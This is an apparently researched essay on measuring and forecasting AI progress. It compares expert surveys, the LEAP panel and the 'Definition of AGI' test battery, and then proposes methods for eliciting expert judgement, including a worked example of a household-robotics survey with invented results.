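In January 2015 the two kinds of survey seemed to contradict each other. Researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but Hanson's respondents said that most fields had covered 5–10% of the distance in twenty years, with little sign of acceleration. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) listed nine possible explanations and proposed asking a larger group both questions.

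The 2016 ESPAI did that, and the contradiction seemed to disappear. The fractional-progress answers implied human-level AI in 2056, 36 years from 2020. The date answers gave 2061 with the usual averaging, 2058 with Zhang and colleagues' method, and 2057 in a comparison Grace and colleagues made with another survey. These dates are 37 to 41 years from 2020.

The match counts against Grace's suggestion that a question about dates leads people to take the over-optimistic inside view, while one about distance covered leads them to take the outside view. If that were the main reason for the contradiction, the date question should have produced clearly earlier dates in 2016 as well, but it produced slightly later ones. The match instead supports her simplest explanation, that Hanson had asked only a few people and had happened upon slow fields or people who were hard to impress. The 2016 results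 are also compatible with another possibility she raised, that people had agreed with Hanson because he was talking to them in person.

But the match holds only for the overall medians and disappears when respondents are grouped by experience. The 2016 dates did not depend on seniority, so the table uses the overall 2016 date for every group.

| Time in the area | Year implied by distance covered | Date given for HLMI |
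|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 2044 | About 2060 |
| 10 years or more | 2106 | About 2060 |
| 20 years or more | 2162 | About 2060 |

Newcomers' distances implied an earlier year than their dates, and veterans' distances implied a much later one. The overall medians agree because the sample happened to contain the right mixture of the two. Among people with twenty years' experience, the only ones Hanson wanted to hear from, the contradiction of 2015 is still there, and it is about a century wide. (With only eight such people, its exact size means little.)

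The size of the gap also depends on which date question is used. If AI Impacts had compared the distances with the 2016 answers about occupations, which gave 2138, it would have found a gap of 82 years. In 2023 the distances implied 19 years, the HLMI question gave 24 and the occupations question gave 93. Grace and colleagues correctly describe the first two as "not vastly different", but there was no reason before the survey to expect the distances to agree with the HLMI question rather than the occupations question.

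The two methods also measure different things. One estimates when a typical research area will reach human level, and the other estimates when machines will do everything better than people, which should come later. Correcting the straight-line projections for acceleration would make the two results diverge again.

Several of Grace's other explanations are still open. She suggested that both questions might be too difficult for the answers to mean anything. Framing effects are some evidence of this for dates. People also seem to report similar percentages however long their careers have been, which is some evidence of it for distances. She also suggested that researchers might expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI without much help from the rest. Nobody tested whether they believed this in 2015, but the progress of language models since then makes the belief look sensible.

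### How the 2016 milestones fared

Forecasts of HLMI can't be scored yet, but the 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Respondents gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. If the experts were well calibrated, at least about half of those 20 should have been feasible by then.

Two of the six dates in Grace and colleagues' summary have now passed. Respondents expected machines to translate as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages by 2024, and to write a good high-school history essay by 2026. Language models could do both by about 2023. The other four dates are still in the future: driving a truck (2027), working in a shop (2031), writing a bestseller (2049) and performing surgery (2053).

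Even the essay milestone is arguable, because its full description required an essay that would get a high grade and "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 such detectors looked for copied text, which a language model can easily avoid. Schools later bought programs meant to detect AI writing, and if these count, whether a language model has reached the milestone depends on which program the school uses.

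Other milestones are hard to score because of the word "feasible". In the later rounds AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. One milestone is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, perhaps 50,000. If no lab has done this, it may not be possible yet, or no lab may have cared to try. The milestone for the video game StarCraft II is hard to score for a different reason. It required a machine that saw only a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 but received data about the game directly, so whether it counts depends on how strictly the judge applies that requirement.

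Respondents in later surveys can't settle such cases either. Grace and colleagues kept all the old milestones in the questionnaire, including any that AI had already reached, and report that the expected date for 15 of 18 tasks was later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The later dates don't necessarily mean that progress disappointed the experts, because the earliest date anyone can give is the date of the survey. If researchers in 2016 expected a task by 2020, and machines managed it in 2019, a respondent in 2023 who answers "zero years" gives a date three years later than the 2016 forecast.

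The averaging method can also affect the score. Grace and colleagues reported 2049 as the 2016 forecast for a *New York Times* bestseller. Zhang and colleagues averaged differently and reported it as 2059, while the forecast from their own respondents in 2019 was 2034. A book that reached the list in 2040 would be nine years early by the first date, nineteen years early by the second and six years late by the third.

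Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected the longest wait for one that AI Impacts had added: solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". They gave it an even chance of happening by 2050, 27 years away. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Häggström discussed settled one of those problems after only three years. A strict judge might not count the proof if people guided the AI, but respondents who expected to wait until 2050 still misjudged the pace.

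Underestimates have also been common in shorter-term forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have strong measured records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it by more, as had the general public. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd also scored his own forecasts from March 2025, which were too slow.

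## Fixing the definition in advance: an expert panel and a test battery

Many of the 2016 milestones are hard to score because their wording is ambiguous. Two newer projects try to fix their definitions in advance. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same experts for forecasts every month and gives them written rules for deciding who was right. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten kinds of test to compute what percentage of human-level ability a machine has, and involves no forecasts.

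### The same people every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts earn about $167 per wave, plus prizes for accuracy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave.

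Asking the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds, whereas ESPAI mostly compares different groups of respondents. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

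Recruitment was as difficult as in other surveys. The institute drew up a pool of 4,013 experts, and 280 of them, or 7%, took part. The remaining panelists came from other sources, such as recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, under a broad definition that included anyone working mainly on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, the results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but unrecorded differences of opinion could remain, as with ESPAI.

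A panel can also lose members. The number of experts answering fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% before the third. If those who find the questions silly drop out, the panel's average could change without anyone changing their mind. LEAP does well on seniority, however. Half of its respondents have more than ten years' experience, while the median ESPAI respondent in 2023 had five years in their area.

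### The good accountant of 2025

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

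Fixing the year matters because people will use AI too. By 2040 a good accountant with AI tools may do in a morning what took a week in 2025. If the system had to beat the accountants of its own day, the target would move further away whenever AI improved. The definition is therefore frozen in the sense Hanson wanted, and this time it was written down at the start.

But it doesn't come with measurements of how well the best tenth of accountants, translators or architects worked in 2025. Somebody judging a system in 2045 will have to reconstruct the human standard from records and memory, much as Vera had to reconstruct the robots of 1995.

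The question is whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Few of today's panelists will still be there near the end of that period, and their successors may also be stricter or looser. Because the definition covers "every" such occupation, a sceptic needs only one exception to vote no, and the AI effect will make exceptions easy to find. A more generous panel might ignore a few exceptions and vote yes. The institute's own summary differs from the definition. A footnote describes the target as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is harder because it asks for top performance, but easier because it doesn't require success in every occupation.

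A panel vote makes sense because no official body is going to certify AGI. But the survey answers are forecasts of how a future panel will vote, and that panel could reach a majority years after the first system meets the definition, or before any system does.

The median expert and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives the overall chance.

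| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, which is only approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. That is ten years later than ESPAI's 2047, even though ESPAI's milestone, machines that can do every task, including physical ones, should be harder to reach. The wait for the panel's agreement may explain some of the difference.

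### A quarter of the votes

In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists answered a broader question about the state of AI at the end of 2030. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops cures for cancer by itself. Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match. On average, the experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

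The institute originally reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

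A panelist's forecast of how many of the panel will choose the rapid scenario doesn't reveal how much progress that panelist expects, as two invented panelists, Ana and Ben, show. Ana sees a 20% chance of obviously rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise 10%. Her average is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects a quarter of the panel to be easily impressed, so he also answers 25%. If Ana gave the most likely result instead of the average, she would answer 10% without having changed her mind about AI.

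A co-author of the report, not speaking officially for the institute, defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote produces a number that the institute can score to reward accuracy. The co-author added that LEAP asks many types of question because no single one can meet every need. In December 2025 the institute corrected the report's wording, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Some panelists may have read the question as the institute first described it, and their answers can't be corrected.

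*A major flaw* also objected that the slow scenario contains a lot of progress and that panelists had no option for stagnation. The author replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who had the same page of text and could try the same AI systems disagreed about whether a scenario for 2030 was already true in 2025. A fractional-progress question has the same weakness, because fixing the goal doesn't make experts agree about where the field is now.

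### How the forecasts have done

LEAP's short-term questions are easier to check, and AI has mostly progressed faster than the panel expected. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so the 2030 forecast came true about five years early. Todd gives a higher best score of 53% by the end of 2025.

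A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. These small numbers make the jump sound less dramatic, but the experts had expected it to take until 2030.

The table shows how this and three other forecasts turned out. The outcomes are mostly from Todd, who is on the panel himself.

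| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, problems that could take a mathematics PhD student days | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
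| Work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The third forecast had nearly come true before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published the 3.1-hour result for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, and panelists had until 11 May to answer.

A single mistake about the general pace of AI would produce all of these misses, so they are not independent. Todd says his own forecasts were too slow because he gave too much weight to the possibility that the faster progress since 2024 would fade, and because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

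The Forecasting Research Institute had already found the same bias in a study published in September 2025. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress on three older tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

Todd's comparison ranks superforecasters below experts, but the gap may not last. In the first waves the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly slower progress. By spring 2026 the superforecasters had revised their views more than the experts had, and they gave earlier dates for both AGI and AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (2028, against the experts' 2030). Company leaders ranked highest. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. They see new models before anyone else, so their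 ranking may reflect better information more than better judgement.

Epoch AI reviewed a separate survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress for 2025. Most found the survey through posts on X and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, so few respondents would have qualified for Hanson's survey. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

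| Measure | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They did well on the first two tests, less well on the others, and badly on revenue. The comparison with LEAP isn't quite fair, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and LEAP's FrontierMath forecast was for 2030. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that judging progress well requires long experience.

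Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. This complicates LEAP's aim of using accuracy on near-term forecasts to learn whose distant forecasts to trust. People can agree about next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the tests mean. One year is a short trial, however, and differences may emerge over a longer period.

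### Ten kinds of test

LEAP defines AGI by the work it can do, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The second definition leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a system could meet it and still fail LEAP's.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The list has ten domains, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

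| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
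| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 57% looks like an answer to a fractional-progress question. The score rose 30 points in about 2.4 years, between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025. If that pace continued, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, and AI would reach 100% in early 2029.

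The separate scores make that date look doubtful. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models, and those three domains account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If they never improved and all the others reached full marks, the total would stop at 77%. A real advantage of the battery is that readers can see this, which they could not do if an expert answered 57% from general impressions.

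### The same scores, averaged differently

Adding up the points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no memory isn't generally intelligent, however good its mathematics. He keeps the domain scores but averages them differently.

Take a system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is 50. The geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30. The harmonic mean, which depends even more on the lower score, is 18. All three come from one formula. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ,

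Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
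| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(He starts from 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, apparently because he uses a slightly higher score for working memory.)

On Fourati's measure, the same straight-line extrapolation from the two models' scores reaches 100% in 2036 instead of 2029, although the models themselves haven't changed.

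The stricter averages are very sensitive to scores near zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends on which number he picks. The 16% corresponds to treating GPT-5's memory storage as 0.0001% of human level. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would have been 39%, even though no realistic memory test could tell 0.0001% from 1%. He also imagines a later model whose only improvement is a memory storage score of 30%. That adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

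Fourati points out that his 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support because the two percentages are on different scales, and GPT-5's score on an easier reasoning test would have been close to a more generous average.

Weak memory limits what an assistant can do, so Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean overstates the ability of an uneven system. How much it limits the assistant depends on whether something else can substitute for memory. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar complaint about the equal weights, but notes that current models get around weak memory by processing very long texts or looking things up in external storage. He considers this faking. An employer might not care, as long as the assistant could use what she had told it the day before.

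### The experts inside the battery

*A Definition of AGI* replaces one expert's overall impression with many smaller judgements. These judgements are easier to inspect, but most readers will see only the total score.

The weights are the most obvious of these judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but other choices would also be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and 63% if memory storage counted for nothing.

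The division into domains also affects the weights. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew listed sixteen broad human abilities, one of which covers both storing and retrieving long-term memories. *A Definition of AGI* splits this ability in two, which gives memory twice the weight. Merging the two, with nine equal domains, would raise GPT-5's score to 61%. The split is still a choice, although it has expert backing, since McGrew is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*.

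The parts of each domain are also weighted. In hearing, speech recognition is worth four of the ten points and musical judgement is worth one. GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and none for music, rhythm or telling speech sounds apart. If the five parts had counted equally, its hearing score would have been about 3 instead of 6.

The choice of weights and type of average matters less for people, because people who do well in one domain tend to do well in the others. If all ten domain scores were the same, every set of weights and every type of average would give the same total. GPT-5's domain scores range from zero to full marks, so its total depends heavily on these choices.

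*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, argues that borrowing the domains from an older theory helps because nobody can quietly drop one after seeing how a model performs. But it notes that people chose the weights and adapted tests later, with AI in mind, rather than taking them from the theory. It adds that the definition doesn't require a system to act autonomously and doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

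The choice of pass mark is also a judgement. The highest level the battery measures is that of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Proving the Riemann hypothesis therefore could not add any points, although a mathematician asked about the field's progress would almost certainly mention it.

The table in *A Definition of AGI* stops at GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, was still using its scores. Updating them takes work because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than provide a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Anyone may assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the battery from going out of date, but only the ten domains are fixed. Somebody who scored a 2026 model with harder memory tests would still be following the definition, and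 could report less progress than somebody who kept the examples from 2025.

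## How to design a survey of progress

Anyone who wants to know how far a field has come since 2006 has to recover the old goal from documents, because a definition fixed today can only help later surveys, such as one of AI in 2046. They also need experts to judge how much of that goal the field has achieved. People who collect expert judgements about volcanoes, food poisoning and ice sheets have developed good methods for doing this, although they have mostly tested these methods on questions whose answers somebody could look up or soon check.

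### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The experts first answer *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, they give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the scale into four bins. If an expert judges uncertainty well, then over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

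The *calibration score* measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. For N questions, with shares s₁ to s₄ of the true values in the four bins and expected shares p₁ to p₄, the analyst computes

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

A perfect fit gives zero. The analyst then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to calculate the score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The *information score* is higher for narrower ranges.

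Suppose two experts, Lena and Marc, answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Lena always gives 20, 50 and 80 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and Marc always gives 40, 50 and 60. Lena's outer bins each cover 20% of the scale and her inner bins each cover 30%, so her information score is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.30), or about 0.23.

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
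|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 99% |
| Marc | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1% |

Marc's ranges are a third as wide as Lena's, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so he has almost no influence on the combined forecast. If only four had fallen outside, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his weight 43%. In practice, the analyst also sets a minimum calibration score and ignores anyone below it.

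Two seed questions out of ten should probably not matter much when judging an expert's calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.

Related questions make the problem worse, because one surprise can make an expert wrong on all of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test designed to wrongly fail 5% of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. This would be a serious problem in AI, where scores on many benchmarks rise together when better models come out.

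Even so, the weights seem to help. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined forecasts. Forecasts using these weights scored better than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the forecasts using these weights scored better in 42.

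These comparisons used the same two scores that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this may have favoured Cooke's method in an earlier comparison. But Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the forecasts came to the truth, which neither score measures. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining everyone's full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them, and weighting the experts reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

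Colson and Cooke point out that analysts can rarely check the answers they want, which is why they need experts. Seed questions about AI would have the same limit. In Epoch AI's survey, for example, weights based on the one-year forecasts would hardly have favoured either the people who expected HLMI soon or those who expected it later. For a fractional-progress question, seed questions can test what an expert knows about the progress already made, but not her judgement of how much work remains, because nobody has done that work yet.

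### Anonymous rounds and discussion

Japan's technology surveys use the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Between rounds of questions, experts see only an anonymous summary of each other's answers, so the group can pool its knowledge without the most senior or talkative person dominating.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback by asking students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about 350 factual questions of the kind an almanac answers. Discussion made group estimates worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback made them better more often than worse. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) tallied the results of later comparisons. Delphi groups beat the averages of people who had never interacted by twelve studies to two, with two ties, and beat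 ordinary meetings by five to one, with one tie.

Many of these studies also used students, who had little reason to defend a first guess about something like the diameter of Jupiter. Experts are harder to sway, and perhaps they should be. When Rowe and Wright gave people other panelists' reasons instead of their averages, fewer changed their forecasts, but those who did were more likely to improve them. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that experts are more useful for assessing the present than for predicting change. If so, a survey should separate an expert's assessment of the field from her forecast, so that readers can trust the assessment more.

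The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to the anonymous rounds. Each expert researches the question and makes a private estimate. The group then sees and discusses all the estimates, and each expert privately estimates again. The analyst averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, recommend asking each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

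*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. The true figure was 0.14. During the discussion, one participant realised that an answer of 60 should have been 0.6, and another had misplaced the reef on the map. A survey without discussion would have included both mistakes in its average.

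The group averages were usually at least as accurate as the median individual. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, which is some evidence against Hanson's rule that respondents need twenty years in their field. But participants were estimating events a few months away, and experience may matter more for describing what a field was like in the past.

Hemming and colleagues had to drop a question about stranded turtles because the people collecting the data changed their methods during the study. Evidently, even the definition of a simple count can change within months.

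### Rating the same described cases

Two experts who agree about their field can still give very different percentages because they use the scale differently. *Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of invented cases that every respondent rates along with the real one. The analyst can then see where each person places the real case relative to the invented ones.

Suppose Vera and two colleagues rate progress on doing the laundry, from 0% for the robots of 2006 to 100% for a typical adult. They also rate two robots from descriptions. Robot P can fold a towel that somebody has laid flat on a table. Robot Q can empty a mixed basket and fold the towels and shirts.

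| Respondent | Robot P | Robot Q | Today's best robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Jonas | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Mei | 5% | 15% | 20% |

Vera and Jonas gave very different percentages for today's robots, but both placed them between P and Q. Vera and Mei both answered 20%, but Mei thinks today's robots are better than Q. Without the vignettes, an analyst would conclude that Vera agrees with Mei and disagrees with Jonas.

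King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed the method for comparisons between countries in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* explains that people in China rated their own say in politics higher than people in Mexico did, but correcting the ratings with vignettes reversed the order because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for having a say. Eyesight provided a better check because an eye test could measure it directly. Slovaks saw better than Chinese respondents but rated their own sight lower, and the vignette correction restored the order found by the test.

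The correction depends on two assumptions, which *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* sets out. Respondents must understand the descriptions in the same way, and they must judge the invented cases by the same standard as the real one. Vera might break the second by judging a real robot from her own laboratory more leniently than the invented ones. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions in eight countries and found that neither held between countries, although the first held within some of them. Roboticists who read the same journals may come closer to meeting both assumptions, but the survey's designers would have to test this.

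### A proposed survey of household robotics since 2006

A survey of progress in household robotics could combine these methods. The design below is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

To choose the goals, two researchers separately read conference papers, funding calls and workshop programmes from 2006, and copy out every household task the authors wanted robots to do. They find 30 tasks, but can agree on what would count as success for only 20. The other ten include some of the most ambitious, such as helping an old person to live at home. Dropping them makes the field look closer to its goal than it is, so the surveyors publish the rejected tasks and ask each respondent for one rough rating of all ten together.

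The researchers compile a second list of 20 tasks from documents of 2026 by the same procedure. Eight tasks appear on both lists.

The 2006 conference programmes name 1,000 authors, of whom 400 still work in the field and 600 have left. The surveyors write to all of them and receive answers from 160 who stayed and 40 who left. They assign people at random to one of the two lists, keeping the same mix of stayers and leavers in each half.

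Among recipients of the 2006 list, stayers report average progress of 46% and leavers 36%. The plain average is 44%, closer to the stayers' figure because they are much more likely to answer. Weighting the two groups by their true numbers gives 40%, which raises the implied wait from 25 years to 30. The weighting corrects for having too few leavers, but not for any difference between the leavers who answer and those who don't. Jiang and colleagues advise recording why experts decline, which would at least show whether some refused because they thought the field hopeless.

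Each respondent rates six randomly chosen tasks on a scale from the best robots of 2006 (0%) to a typical adult working in an unfamiliar home (100%). Vignettes like P and Q describe states in between. Equal percentages may not take equal time, so respondents rate the field in both 2016 and 2026. If the averages are 10% and 40%, progress was three times as fast in the second decade. The remaining 60% would take 20 years at that pace, compared with 30 years at the average pace since 2006.

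The survey has separate sections on how money, staff and computing power changed over the two decades, how they are likely to change next, and when robots will be able to do each task. Half the respondents answer the section on robots first, so that the surveyors can see whether answering one section influences the answers to the others.

The survey should also include a few modest tasks that robots might manage by 2028. Grace suggested using predictions that people could check sooner to compare questions about past progress with questions that ask for dates. Results on these tasks would show which type of question predicts better over two years.

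Seed questions could ask about the starting point, for example how often a particular robot of 2006 managed to pick up a mug in a published test. The answers would show whether respondents remember the robots of 2006 correctly, which a then-test alone can't do. The surveyors should report the scores but not use them to weight the expected dates, since people who remember old robots well may not forecast new ones well.

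A second group of fifteen engineers, who didn't take part in the survey, judges the tasks on both lists using recordings and test results from 2006, 2016 and 2026, including failures where the surveyors can get them. They follow the IDEA protocol without seeing the survey's answers. Their first estimates are private, so they show how much independent judges disagree, which the Japanese panels' joint decisions did not.

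Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply, which is another reason to include the small group. In this design, the large survey measures what people in the field believe, and the small group examines the evidence behind those beliefs.

Suppose the engineers put progress on the 2006 list at 30% and the surveyed experts put it at 40%. The experts may have been generous to their own field, or they may know of results missing from the evidence. The surveyors can find the tasks on which the two groups differ most and ask both groups about them, which is more useful than averaging the two estimates.

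### Measuring how far the baseline has moved

A *split-sample test* uses both lists. A random half of the respondents judge progress since 2006 towards the frozen definition, and the other half judge it towards today's definition. Because the split is random, a large difference between the two groups' answers should come from the definitions.

| Average progress since 2006 | 2006 list | 2026 list |
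|---|---|---|
| The eight tasks on both lists | 25% | 25% |
| The twelve tasks on only one list | 50% | 10% |
| All twenty tasks | 40% | 16% |
| Years remaining at the average pace | 30 | 105 |

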